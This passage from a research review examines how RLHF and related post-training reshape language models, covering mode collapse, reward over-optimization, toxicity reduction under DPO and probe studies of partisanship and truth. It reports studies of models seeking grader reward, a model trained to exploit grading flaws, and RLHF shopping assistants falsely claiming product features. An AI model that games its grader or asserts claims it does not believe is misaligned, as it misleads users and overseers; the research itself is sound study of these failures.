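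The scope of Turner's essay is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) records an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of their environment. These include PPO, the algorithm used in standard RLHF, so the narrower claim still applies there.

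Some of the disagreement is about words. The training algorithm searches for policies that earn high reward, but the trained policy does not necessarily choose its outputs to earn reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favorably, later added that its main point is only that reward-seeking does not follow by definition. He considers this fully compatible with reward-seeking, and thinks some forms of it are very likely.

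Pretraining also weakens one of Turner's original arguments, that a network early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. A language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now accepts that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts.

### Steering text or predicting it

Charlie Steiner makes a related argument by comparing RLHF with another way to use ratings. Developers can put each text's rating in front of it and train a model to predict the next token as usual. Given a high rating and the start of an answer, the model continues as a highly rated answer would. Steiner regards this model as still a predictor, whereas RLHF trains something like an agent that acts in a world of text, choosing words to reach endings that score well.

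Conditioning and RLHF differ most clearly when several answers are acceptable. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and people give the first a top rating 60% of the time and the second 30%. A model conditioned on a top rating gives the first answer twice as often as the second. If RLHF uses the logarithm of these rates as its reward, its ideal policy has the same 2-to-1 ratio at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the ratio becomes 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1, as if the model had been conditioned on ten independent top ratings. Steiner therefore prefers conditioning when users want varied suggestions. He also expects conditioning to exploit raters' mistakes less, because it can target a score that people regularly achieve instead of the highest possible one. He concedes that the two methods can be very similar and that conditioning tends to perform worse.

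At β = 1 in this example, the outputs can't show whether a network predicts or steers. Both kinds of network would have to favor words that tend to lead to well-rated endings. One might do this by modeling a good writer and the other by estimating the score of each continuation. If both did it perfectly, all their probabilities would match, so collecting more answers to the same prompts would not help distinguish them.

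### Telling apart networks that give the same answers

An experiment with a video game shows how different computations can produce the same behavior. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent seemed to have learned to seek the coin, but when the coin was placed elsewhere, it still ran to the right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use a similar idea to test whether language models act on what they believe a grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The "grader gap" is the first copy's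 rate of using comprehensions minus the second copy's. The gap would be negative for a model that sided with the other authority.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or task completion. To check the method, the researchers measured an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model.

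This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning changes more than the odds of the answers it rewards. Training changed how the model responds to a new belief, and that change might not have shown up in its answers to ordinary coding prompts. But the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the model. A supporter of the persona account could argue that training selected a character who cares about grades, and that the base model could already simulate that character. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that several similar motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. The o3 run also wasn't ordinary preference training, so the trend may not apply to RLHF with a reward model.

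### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a trained model gives much the same answer every time, even when others would be as good. The tilted distribution allows some narrowing, but it doesn't change the relative odds of equally rewarded responses.

Ordinary training can break this rule even with a perfect reward. Consider a model that is just a table with one adjustable score $\theta_i$ for each response, where the probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Gradient ascent on expected reward, without a KL penalty, changes the scores at the rate

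$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. Two correct responses have the same $r_i$, but the more common one has a larger $\pi_i$, so its score grows faster. The table follows an invented example until the wrong answer has fallen to about 1%.

| Response | Reward | Before training | After gradient ascent | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
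| Correct, common | 1 | 40% | 96% | 79% |
| Correct, rare | 1 | 10% | 3% | 20% |

The common answer starts 4 times as likely as the rare one and ends 31 times as likely. To correct this, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes scaling rewards by the inverse of each outcome's probability, which would cancel the factor $\pi_i$ in the table.

A KL penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to 4 to 1, but its effect is weak. At β = 0.1, a policy that never gave the rare correct answer would fall only 0.02 short of the best possible objective, so a slightly higher score for the common answer could easily outweigh the benefit of keeping both.

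The direction of the KL divergence explains why RLHF can make a model collapse onto fewer answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that SFT minimizes the divergence from the target to the policy, while RLHF minimizes the divergence from the policy to the target. If a policy drops one of two equally likely answers, the first divergence is infinite, but the second is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Hubinger and colleagues similarly explain that RLHF penalizes a model for saying things people would reject, but only weakly for omitting things they would accept. They add that some collapse might be good for safety, because a model that spreads its probability widely often says things no person would.

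### How much variety models lose

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists several studies in which fine-tuning with reinforcement learning made samples less diverse. It also cites a finding that models expressed a narrow range of political views after RLHF.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They compared 13 checkpoints of the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarization, code, math and story writing. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. Another network converted the answers into vectors, and the average distance between those vectors measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

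Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Think was trained on the written reasoning of two other models. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and was trained on more varied data. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over all tasks.

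| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The models' wording still varied, but the content of their responses became more similar. On story prompts, the base model produced the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so readers who want one good story may not mind the loss of variety.

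Some of the variety was lost because training removed errors, so Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers on six tasks. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On one set of programming problems, only 38% remained. Stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning made them less accurate but did not restore variety. The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the weights, not in the format of the answers.

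The largest losses of variety came from SFT, and reinforcement learning alone preserved most of the base model's variety, which makes it harder to blame RLHF in particular. Losses during SFT are consistent with the equal-odds prediction because the reference model for preference training is usually the SFT model. SFT does not necessarily reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

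The 23-point loss during Instruct's DPO stage is more relevant, but it doesn't show that the prediction failed. The prediction is that responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and average variety can drop even if they do. A direct test would check whether pairs of responses with the same reward also have the same $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so the 16 answers were less varied than the models' full distributions.

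### When the reward itself favors sameness

A policy can lose variety because it follows its reward correctly, and the tilted distribution predicts this loss exactly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the ideal RLHF policy greatly overrepresents majority preferences. Suppose the reference model uses two synonyms equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy chooses the first synonym about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the other.

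Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes 2025 work by Zhang and others, who found that annotators tend to favor responses to which the base model assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, and a reward model that perfectly captured people's preferences would preserve it.

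A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let the reward be the response's quality plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Two responses of equal quality then end up with odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

When α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so initial odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. The rule about equal rewards does not apply because the responses, though equally good, no longer receive equal rewards. Someone who judged only their quality would wrongly conclude that the formula had failed.

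If familiarity bias causes much of the collapse, the rarer answers might still be easy to bring out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a prompting method in which the user requests several answers with a probability for each, then samples from that list. A model that may give the same coffee joke each time it is prompted for one has to write others when prompted for five. The method changes no weights, so any variety it recovers was still available in the trained model.

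Rater bias can't account for all the measured losses, because much of the drop in Olmo 3 came during SFT, where no one compares responses. Supporters of the reweighting view can reasonably attribute some of the loss from preference training to the reward, but it is unclear how much.

### Over-optimization

Training too hard on a reward model can also make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained and validated smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy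 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted to each setting, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and the formula correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

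Random noise in the proxy could explain a smaller-than-expected gain in gold score, but not a decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance as the gold score, and both were normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score would still raise the gold score by half a point on average. Something else must have caused the decline, such as responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

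Best-of-n over-optimizes too, although it never changes the model, so over-optimization is not evidence that training does more than reweight. A distribution tilted toward a flawed reward would have the same problem. Comparing the two methods is more informative, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. The ideal tilt has the highest possible mean reward for a given divergence, so it must match or beat best-of-n on the proxy score. A policy that scores lower than best-of-n at the same divergence is therefore not an ideal tilt, and some of its divergence from the starting model did not increase the reward. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raise the KL divergence without improving either score.

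Adding an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much like stopping training early. The researchers therefore left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments, but warned that the result could depend on the training settings. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the higher proxy score still means the penalty produced a different policy, which might generalize differently.

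*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit, follow the same overoptimization curve as reinforcement learning when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold standard. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the safe amount of divergence depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. A fixed KL limit is therefore safer for some datasets than for others.

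### How much the ideal formula can excuse

Supporters of the reweighting view reply that training would reach the tilted distribution given unlimited time and a flexible enough network. Actual runs stop early and often use a weak penalty. Lambert's book describes a KL penalty as standard in most RLHF as of 2026, but Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had none. A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues suggested that typical penalties are so weak that training resembles a Bayesian update on 50 copies of each example. In the formula, this would mean raising the likelihood to the fiftieth power, which is still reweighting but far more extreme than conditioning once on people's approval.

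This reply answers several of the objections well. A weak KL penalty explains why responses can narrow sharply even when rewards differ only slightly, and a flawed reward explains over-optimization. Limited training time explains how the probabilities of equally rewarded answers can diverge, as in the three-answer example. If the reply is right, further training with a KL penalty should eventually restore the variety lost in that example, which can be tested.

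More training may not help when the network can't represent the ideal policy. As the example from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* showed, a weak penalty can then make a narrow policy the best one available, and optimization can converge on it. The ideal formula doesn't predict which valid answers the model will still give, because that depends on the network's structure and the path of training. It also doesn't explain the extra KL divergence that Gao and colleagues observed in reinforcement learning, or o3's growing sensitivity to graders.

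A collapsed model mostly repeats answers that its reference model already favored. Mode collapse is therefore evidence against the exact formula, but it gives little support to the idea that training adds skills or responses the base model lacked.

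## The case that representations stay and their readout changes

On the readout view, post-training leaves a network's representations largely as they were and changes how the network uses them. To test this, researchers have to find a piece of information in the base model, such as whether a text is toxic, find it again after training, and show that the model now uses it differently to produce its answer. Studies of toxic language, partisan text and simple factual judgments have each done part of this.

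### Toxic language after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small older model with 24 layers. They concentrated on the MLPs, where each layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token position, and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each of the layer's 4,096 neurons has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The neuron's activation $m_i$ depends on how well $x$ matches $k_i$. The neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

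To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the team trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or nontoxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of held-out comments. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction, several of which clearly promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored by an automated classifier, so the vector's direction has a causal effect on toxicity.

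The team then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. All of them, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Instead, the model activated the toxic vectors less on average across 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

Lee and colleagues trace this drop to an offset, a fairly consistent shift in the residual stream that moves it away from the toxic neurons' keys. For example, if the match $k_i\cdot x$ were 0.8 before training and the offset contributed −1.0, the match would fall to −0.2 and the neuron would barely activate, even though its own weights were the same.

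Much of the offset comes from inactive neurons. GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If training moves that neuron's value vector slightly in one direction, the neuron pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction, and many such pushes add up. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty favors this solution, but they did not test this by training without the penalty.

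### Many small shifts

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from quieting toxic neurons. They ran DPO on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same preference pairs. In each original model, they then set only the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 23.9% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. It should have reproduced most of the drop if quieting toxic neurons were the main mechanism.

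The rest of the effect is spread over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. The drop in toxicity is the total decrease minus the total increase.

Neurons that write less toxicity fall into four groups, depending on whether the neuron's value vector points toward or away from the toxic direction and whether its activation is positive or negative. The activations in the table are invented, and each value vector has a component of +1 or −1 along the toxic direction. The last two columns give each group's actual share of these neurons.

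| Value vector points | Activation | Amount written along toxic direction | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toward toxicity | −0.10 → −0.11 | −0.10 → −0.11 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | 0.10 → 0.11 | −0.10 → −0.11 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.09 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The earlier explanation covers only the first row. When Yang and colleagues set the neurons in all four groups to their post-DPO activations, toxicity fell more than it had with DPO itself in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. However, this comparison makes the four-group explanation look stronger than it is, because the groups include only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity and leave out the many whose changes increased it.

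Another experiment avoids this problem by using nothing from the trained model. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, choosing the sign of each change from the neuron's value vector. They picked this setting because it balanced low toxicity with text quality. Toxicity was as low as after DPO in Llama and lower in the other three models, though the models did somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. Many tiny shifts can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

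Both studies support the claim that DPO bypasses an ability without deleting it, and behavior suppressed this way can return. But they are weaker evidence that representations stay the same. The surviving value vectors, which promote toxic words, are weights, while the activations changed slightly throughout the network. In Wang and colleagues' formula for sycophancy, an offset mainly changes $z(x)$, the input's position, rather than the readout $\beta$.

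The training data also limit what we can conclude from these results about human preferences. A program generated the toxic half of each pair by pushing GPT-2's activations toward the probe's toxic direction. The data may therefore have favored a change along that one direction, while real preferences concern many properties at once. A single direction may also be too simple for toxicity. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues tried three directions and found that the same neuron could look toxic along one and antitoxic along another.

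### Partisan text in Llama 3.1

A model that writes neutrally about politics still needs to represent partisan arguments, if only to describe them. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for these representations in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. For earlier work, Tam had trained a probe to separate Republicans from Democrats using layer 18 activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Text scores positive along the probe's direction if it resembles Republican tweets and negative if it resembles Democratic ones.

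Tam gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235. After post-training, they ran from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The text also became more neutral. Given the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model wrote in the foundation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The post-trained model, called Instruct, described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The base model called Medicare for All a disaster, while Instruct explained what the proposal would do.

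To help explain the scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets' activations and found five features that tracked recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were active on a few prompts in the base model and on none of the 84 in the Instruct model. Tam then steered both models along two of the features. Steering along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model's description stayed neutral.

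This is good evidence that the readout changed, because the same change to the activations affected one model's text but not the other's. Tam concludes that training severed the causal path from the partisan directions to the text. That seems too strong, since Tam's earlier work found that the full partisan direction still influenced what the Instruct model wrote. Training may instead have weakened the path or made the model less sensitive to single features.

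The probe also came from the Instruct model, so it is not surprising that it finds a partisan direction there. The base model may not represent partisanship along the same direction, and Tam warns that its scores can't be read as political leanings without a probe trained on it. Some of the shrinkage could also reflect differences in how the two models process unfinished sentences of any kind.

Even in the Instruct model, the score measures more than politics. It averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced. About two thirds of the 0.169 came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most responded to numbered points and formal language, a style more common in the Republican tweets.

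Post-training also changed much of what was active at layer 18. Across the 84 prompts, the base model used 706 of the autoencoder's features and the Instruct model used 244. On a typical prompt, only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both. The partisan direction can remain available even when the network's overall representation of a prompt changes a great deal.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 with repeated rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several responses and fine-tuning on the best) and DPO, without reinforcement learning. Tam's comparison covers all of these together, so it can't show which one made the model neutral. It also covers only one model, and an RLHF run with PPO might have had a different effect.

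### Judging whether an AI wrote a text

There is no agreed standard for how much partisanship an answer should express, so a failed readout is easier to measure when the question has a correct answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a human or an AI had written a text. The texts were in German and included unpublished chat messages by students, articles from a local newspaper and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts.

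For each text, Laubrock took the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". If these scores contain useful information, they should be higher for AI texts. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and $d'$ puts this chance on another scale:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. At $d'=0$ the scores separate AI from human texts no better than chance. At $d'=1$ the AI text scores higher than the human text 76% of the time. A negative value means the human texts tend to score as more AI-like. A general bias toward answering "human" lowers every score equally and leaves $d'$ unchanged.

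Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near or below chance. After post-training, Qwen3 8B's answers had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper texts.

Given the same plain prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that started at chance, a drop of that size would reduce the AUC from 50% to about 40%. With three different wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29. The two OLMo families declined by only 0.10 and 0.06.

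The probes' success doesn't show that the models have a sophisticated concept of AI writing, because simple classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better. The useful clues were also specific to each kind of text, so a probe trained on newspaper texts sorted the chat messages the wrong way round. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the measured decline is mostly in the model's relative preferences, which a user who sees only the answers might never notice.

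Post-training also changed how the models used other information in the prompt. Laubrock told them in one version of the prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. An ideal observer would shift the log odds by log 16, or 2.77, between the two versions. The base models shifted by 6–51% of this amount, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount. Some of that increase arises because the post-trained models generally give more extreme probabilities.

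Where developers had released checkpoints from each stage, most of the decline appeared during SFT. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed near zero through reinforcement learning and DPO. OLMo 2 7B fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and ended at −0.44. In OLMo 3 Instruct, however, the decline on the chat messages came during DPO. The study therefore provides more evidence about learning from example responses than about preference training.

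### Exchanging parts between two checkpoints

To locate the change, Laubrock used model stitching to build hybrids from the base and SFT checkpoints, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. If SFT had changed only the last steps toward an answer, the upper layers would determine a hybrid's performance.

Laubrock then used activation patching to test which part of the prompt mattered, replacing the activations at one group of positions with those from the other checkpoint. The prompt contained the text, then the question, then a cue for the answer. Because later positions in a transformer can use information from earlier ones but not the reverse, information about the text reaches the answer through the positions after it.

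The table gives $d'$ on the textbook summaries. The patching results are for layer 16 of 32.

| Network | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| Lower layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| SFT model with base activations after the text | 0.41 | 0.04 |
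| Base model with SFT activations after the text | −0.42 | −0.61 |

The patching results fit the readout view well. Exchanging the activations for the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints, while exchanging those for the text itself at this layer had almost no effect. By the middle of the network, then, the difference depended almost entirely on which checkpoint had processed the question and answer cue.

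The stitching results fit less well with the idea that training changes only a final step. Swapping a few early layers between checkpoints was enough to introduce the decline or remove it. In Apertus, patching at lower layers also showed that the text's own activations accounted for an estimated 22% to 64% of the difference, depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange. In OLMo 2, they accounted for none of it at any layer.

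Some hybrids, such as the Apertus hybrid that reached −0.50, did better or worse than both of their parents, so combining two networks can itself produce effects. Stitching shows which layers' weights are enough to transfer the difference, but the computation that causes it may happen elsewhere.

Results from probes were similar. When Laubrock applied probes from one checkpoint to the other, they lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at the text positions, but between 0.7 and 1.9 on average at the final position of the prompt, in the upper third of the network. The test at the text positions is informative mainly for the chat messages, because many other probes already had the highest measurable score. In several models, newly trained probes at the final position also did worse after post-training, so some of the information was harder to recover there.

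### Negated statements

The second judgment was whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true. Post-training improved these answers. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, with a $d'$ of 4.54, the maximum for this test, but some of the base models' answers barely reflected this distinction or reversed it.

| Model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
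|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement again came during SFT. The two Gemma 3 models also improved, although their base versions rarely gave either answer word much probability. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 already answered perfectly. By contrast, post-training had little effect on most models' answers about varied facts without negation. The base models' answers to those were already close to what the probes could decode, which suggests that they were limited by knowledge rather than readout.

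A further test suggests why the base models went wrong. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied them to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if they detected only whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". In the SFT versions, the probes ranked the statements correctly. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the readout view, because the same kind of truth direction separated the statements differently after SFT.

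The strongest evidence against this view comes from patching. Laubrock took the statement's own activations from the OLMo 2 SFT model and put them into the base model at layer 12. This alone raised $d'$ from 0.34 to 2.59, which is 82% of the gain seen in the full SFT model, whose $d'$ was 3.09. All the layers above were the base model's, so its existing readout could already use the new representation. In this case, SFT had mainly changed how the network represented a negated statement.

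The result held when the statement came before the question, so it did not depend on the SFT model processing the question first. The effect was smaller in the other models, where the statement's activations accounted for at most 45% of the repair in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. From about the middle of the network onward, the positions after the statement accounted for the repair in all four models. By then those positions had already attended to the statement, so patching them also transfers any information they took from a changed representation of it.

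### Training a readout with 2,000 labels

The two judgments may have moved in opposite directions because of what the training data contained. Laubrock searched the roughly 940,000 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. However, a keyword search can miss unusual phrasings, and a correlation in one dataset can't establish the cause.

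Laubrock therefore trained several versions of the OLMo 2 base model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on about 2,000 judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. These judgments were correct in one condition and random in another. In a third, they followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI, whatever the text's real source. The table gives the average $d'$ over three runs per condition.

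| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers about news and textbooks but made those about chat messages worse than chance. Practice with an unrelated yes-or-no question changed little on the last three sets of texts, so the labels themselves must have caused most of the improvement there.

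Training may have connected the answer to features of AI-written news, which would explain the failure on chat messages. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or short strings of letters predicted the answers less well and added little to the probe's predictions. Training seems to have made the answers follow a pattern that the base model already represented, even where following it led to wrong answers.

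Meanwhile, the probes detected little change in the representation of the texts. This is the most direct evidence for the readout view, because Laubrock controlled the training data and predicted which wrong answers would follow. But the experiment used LoRA to train one model to imitate labels, and did not test RLHF. The runs with only ordinary conversations also failed to reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 SFT model. Labels can clearly set the direction of a readout, but the cause of the original decline remains unknown.

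### What a separate readout means for honesty

If a network can represent one thing while its answers follow another, it may have the right information even when it answers wrongly. A wrong answer also isn't necessarily a lie. The base version of Apertus called nearly all negated statements false, which looks more like a failure to handle the word "not" than an attempt to mislead.

Preference training is more worrying because people may reward answers that please them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants with controlled information about each product. When that information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the information was missing, such claims rose from 20.9%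 to 84.5%.

The team also asked the models multiple-choice questions to estimate their beliefs, and measured how closely the claims followed them:

$$\text{Bullshit Index}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, $y$ is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, and $r$ is the correlation between them. An index of 0 means the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means the two are uncorrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it.

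This result is the most relevant to RLHF itself, but it is indirect evidence about representations because the belief estimates come from answers to another question. Laubrock found that such answers can miss information that probes detect. A probe trained on the models' activations before and after RLHF would test the conclusion more directly.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes of this kind, though not on models trained with RLHF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to speak as historical figures and tested false beliefs from each figure's time, such as the idea that light travels through an ether. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

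SFT on in-character answers raised the probe score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model adopted the character almost every time. A longer procedure, DPO followed by fine-tuning on the character's descriptions of itself, raised it by 0.124. In a third version of the model, which narrow training had made broadly misaligned, the score shifted by 0.28 on falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. Some training, possibly including preference training, can therefore change what a network represents as true. The researchers caution that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

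Two models defended the false claims about equally often, even though their truth probes had moved by very different amounts. When someone challenged the claims, the model trained with DPO and self-descriptions defended them 62% of the time and the misaligned model 56%, compared with 14% after SFT alone.

Comparing a probe's output with a model's answers could help auditors find cases where the answers don't reflect what the model represents. But a probe may detect information that the model can't use, as the word-frequency results suggest. And if training has changed the representation itself, the output of a probe trained on the new model may match a false answer.

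## Which internal features and weights change

Training affected the network differently for toxicity, partisanship and negation, which are all narrow properties. Other researchers have compared base models with their trained versions more broadly, looking at several kinds of knowledge and behavior, whole dictionaries of features, or every weight in the network.

### Factual knowledge, truth and refusal

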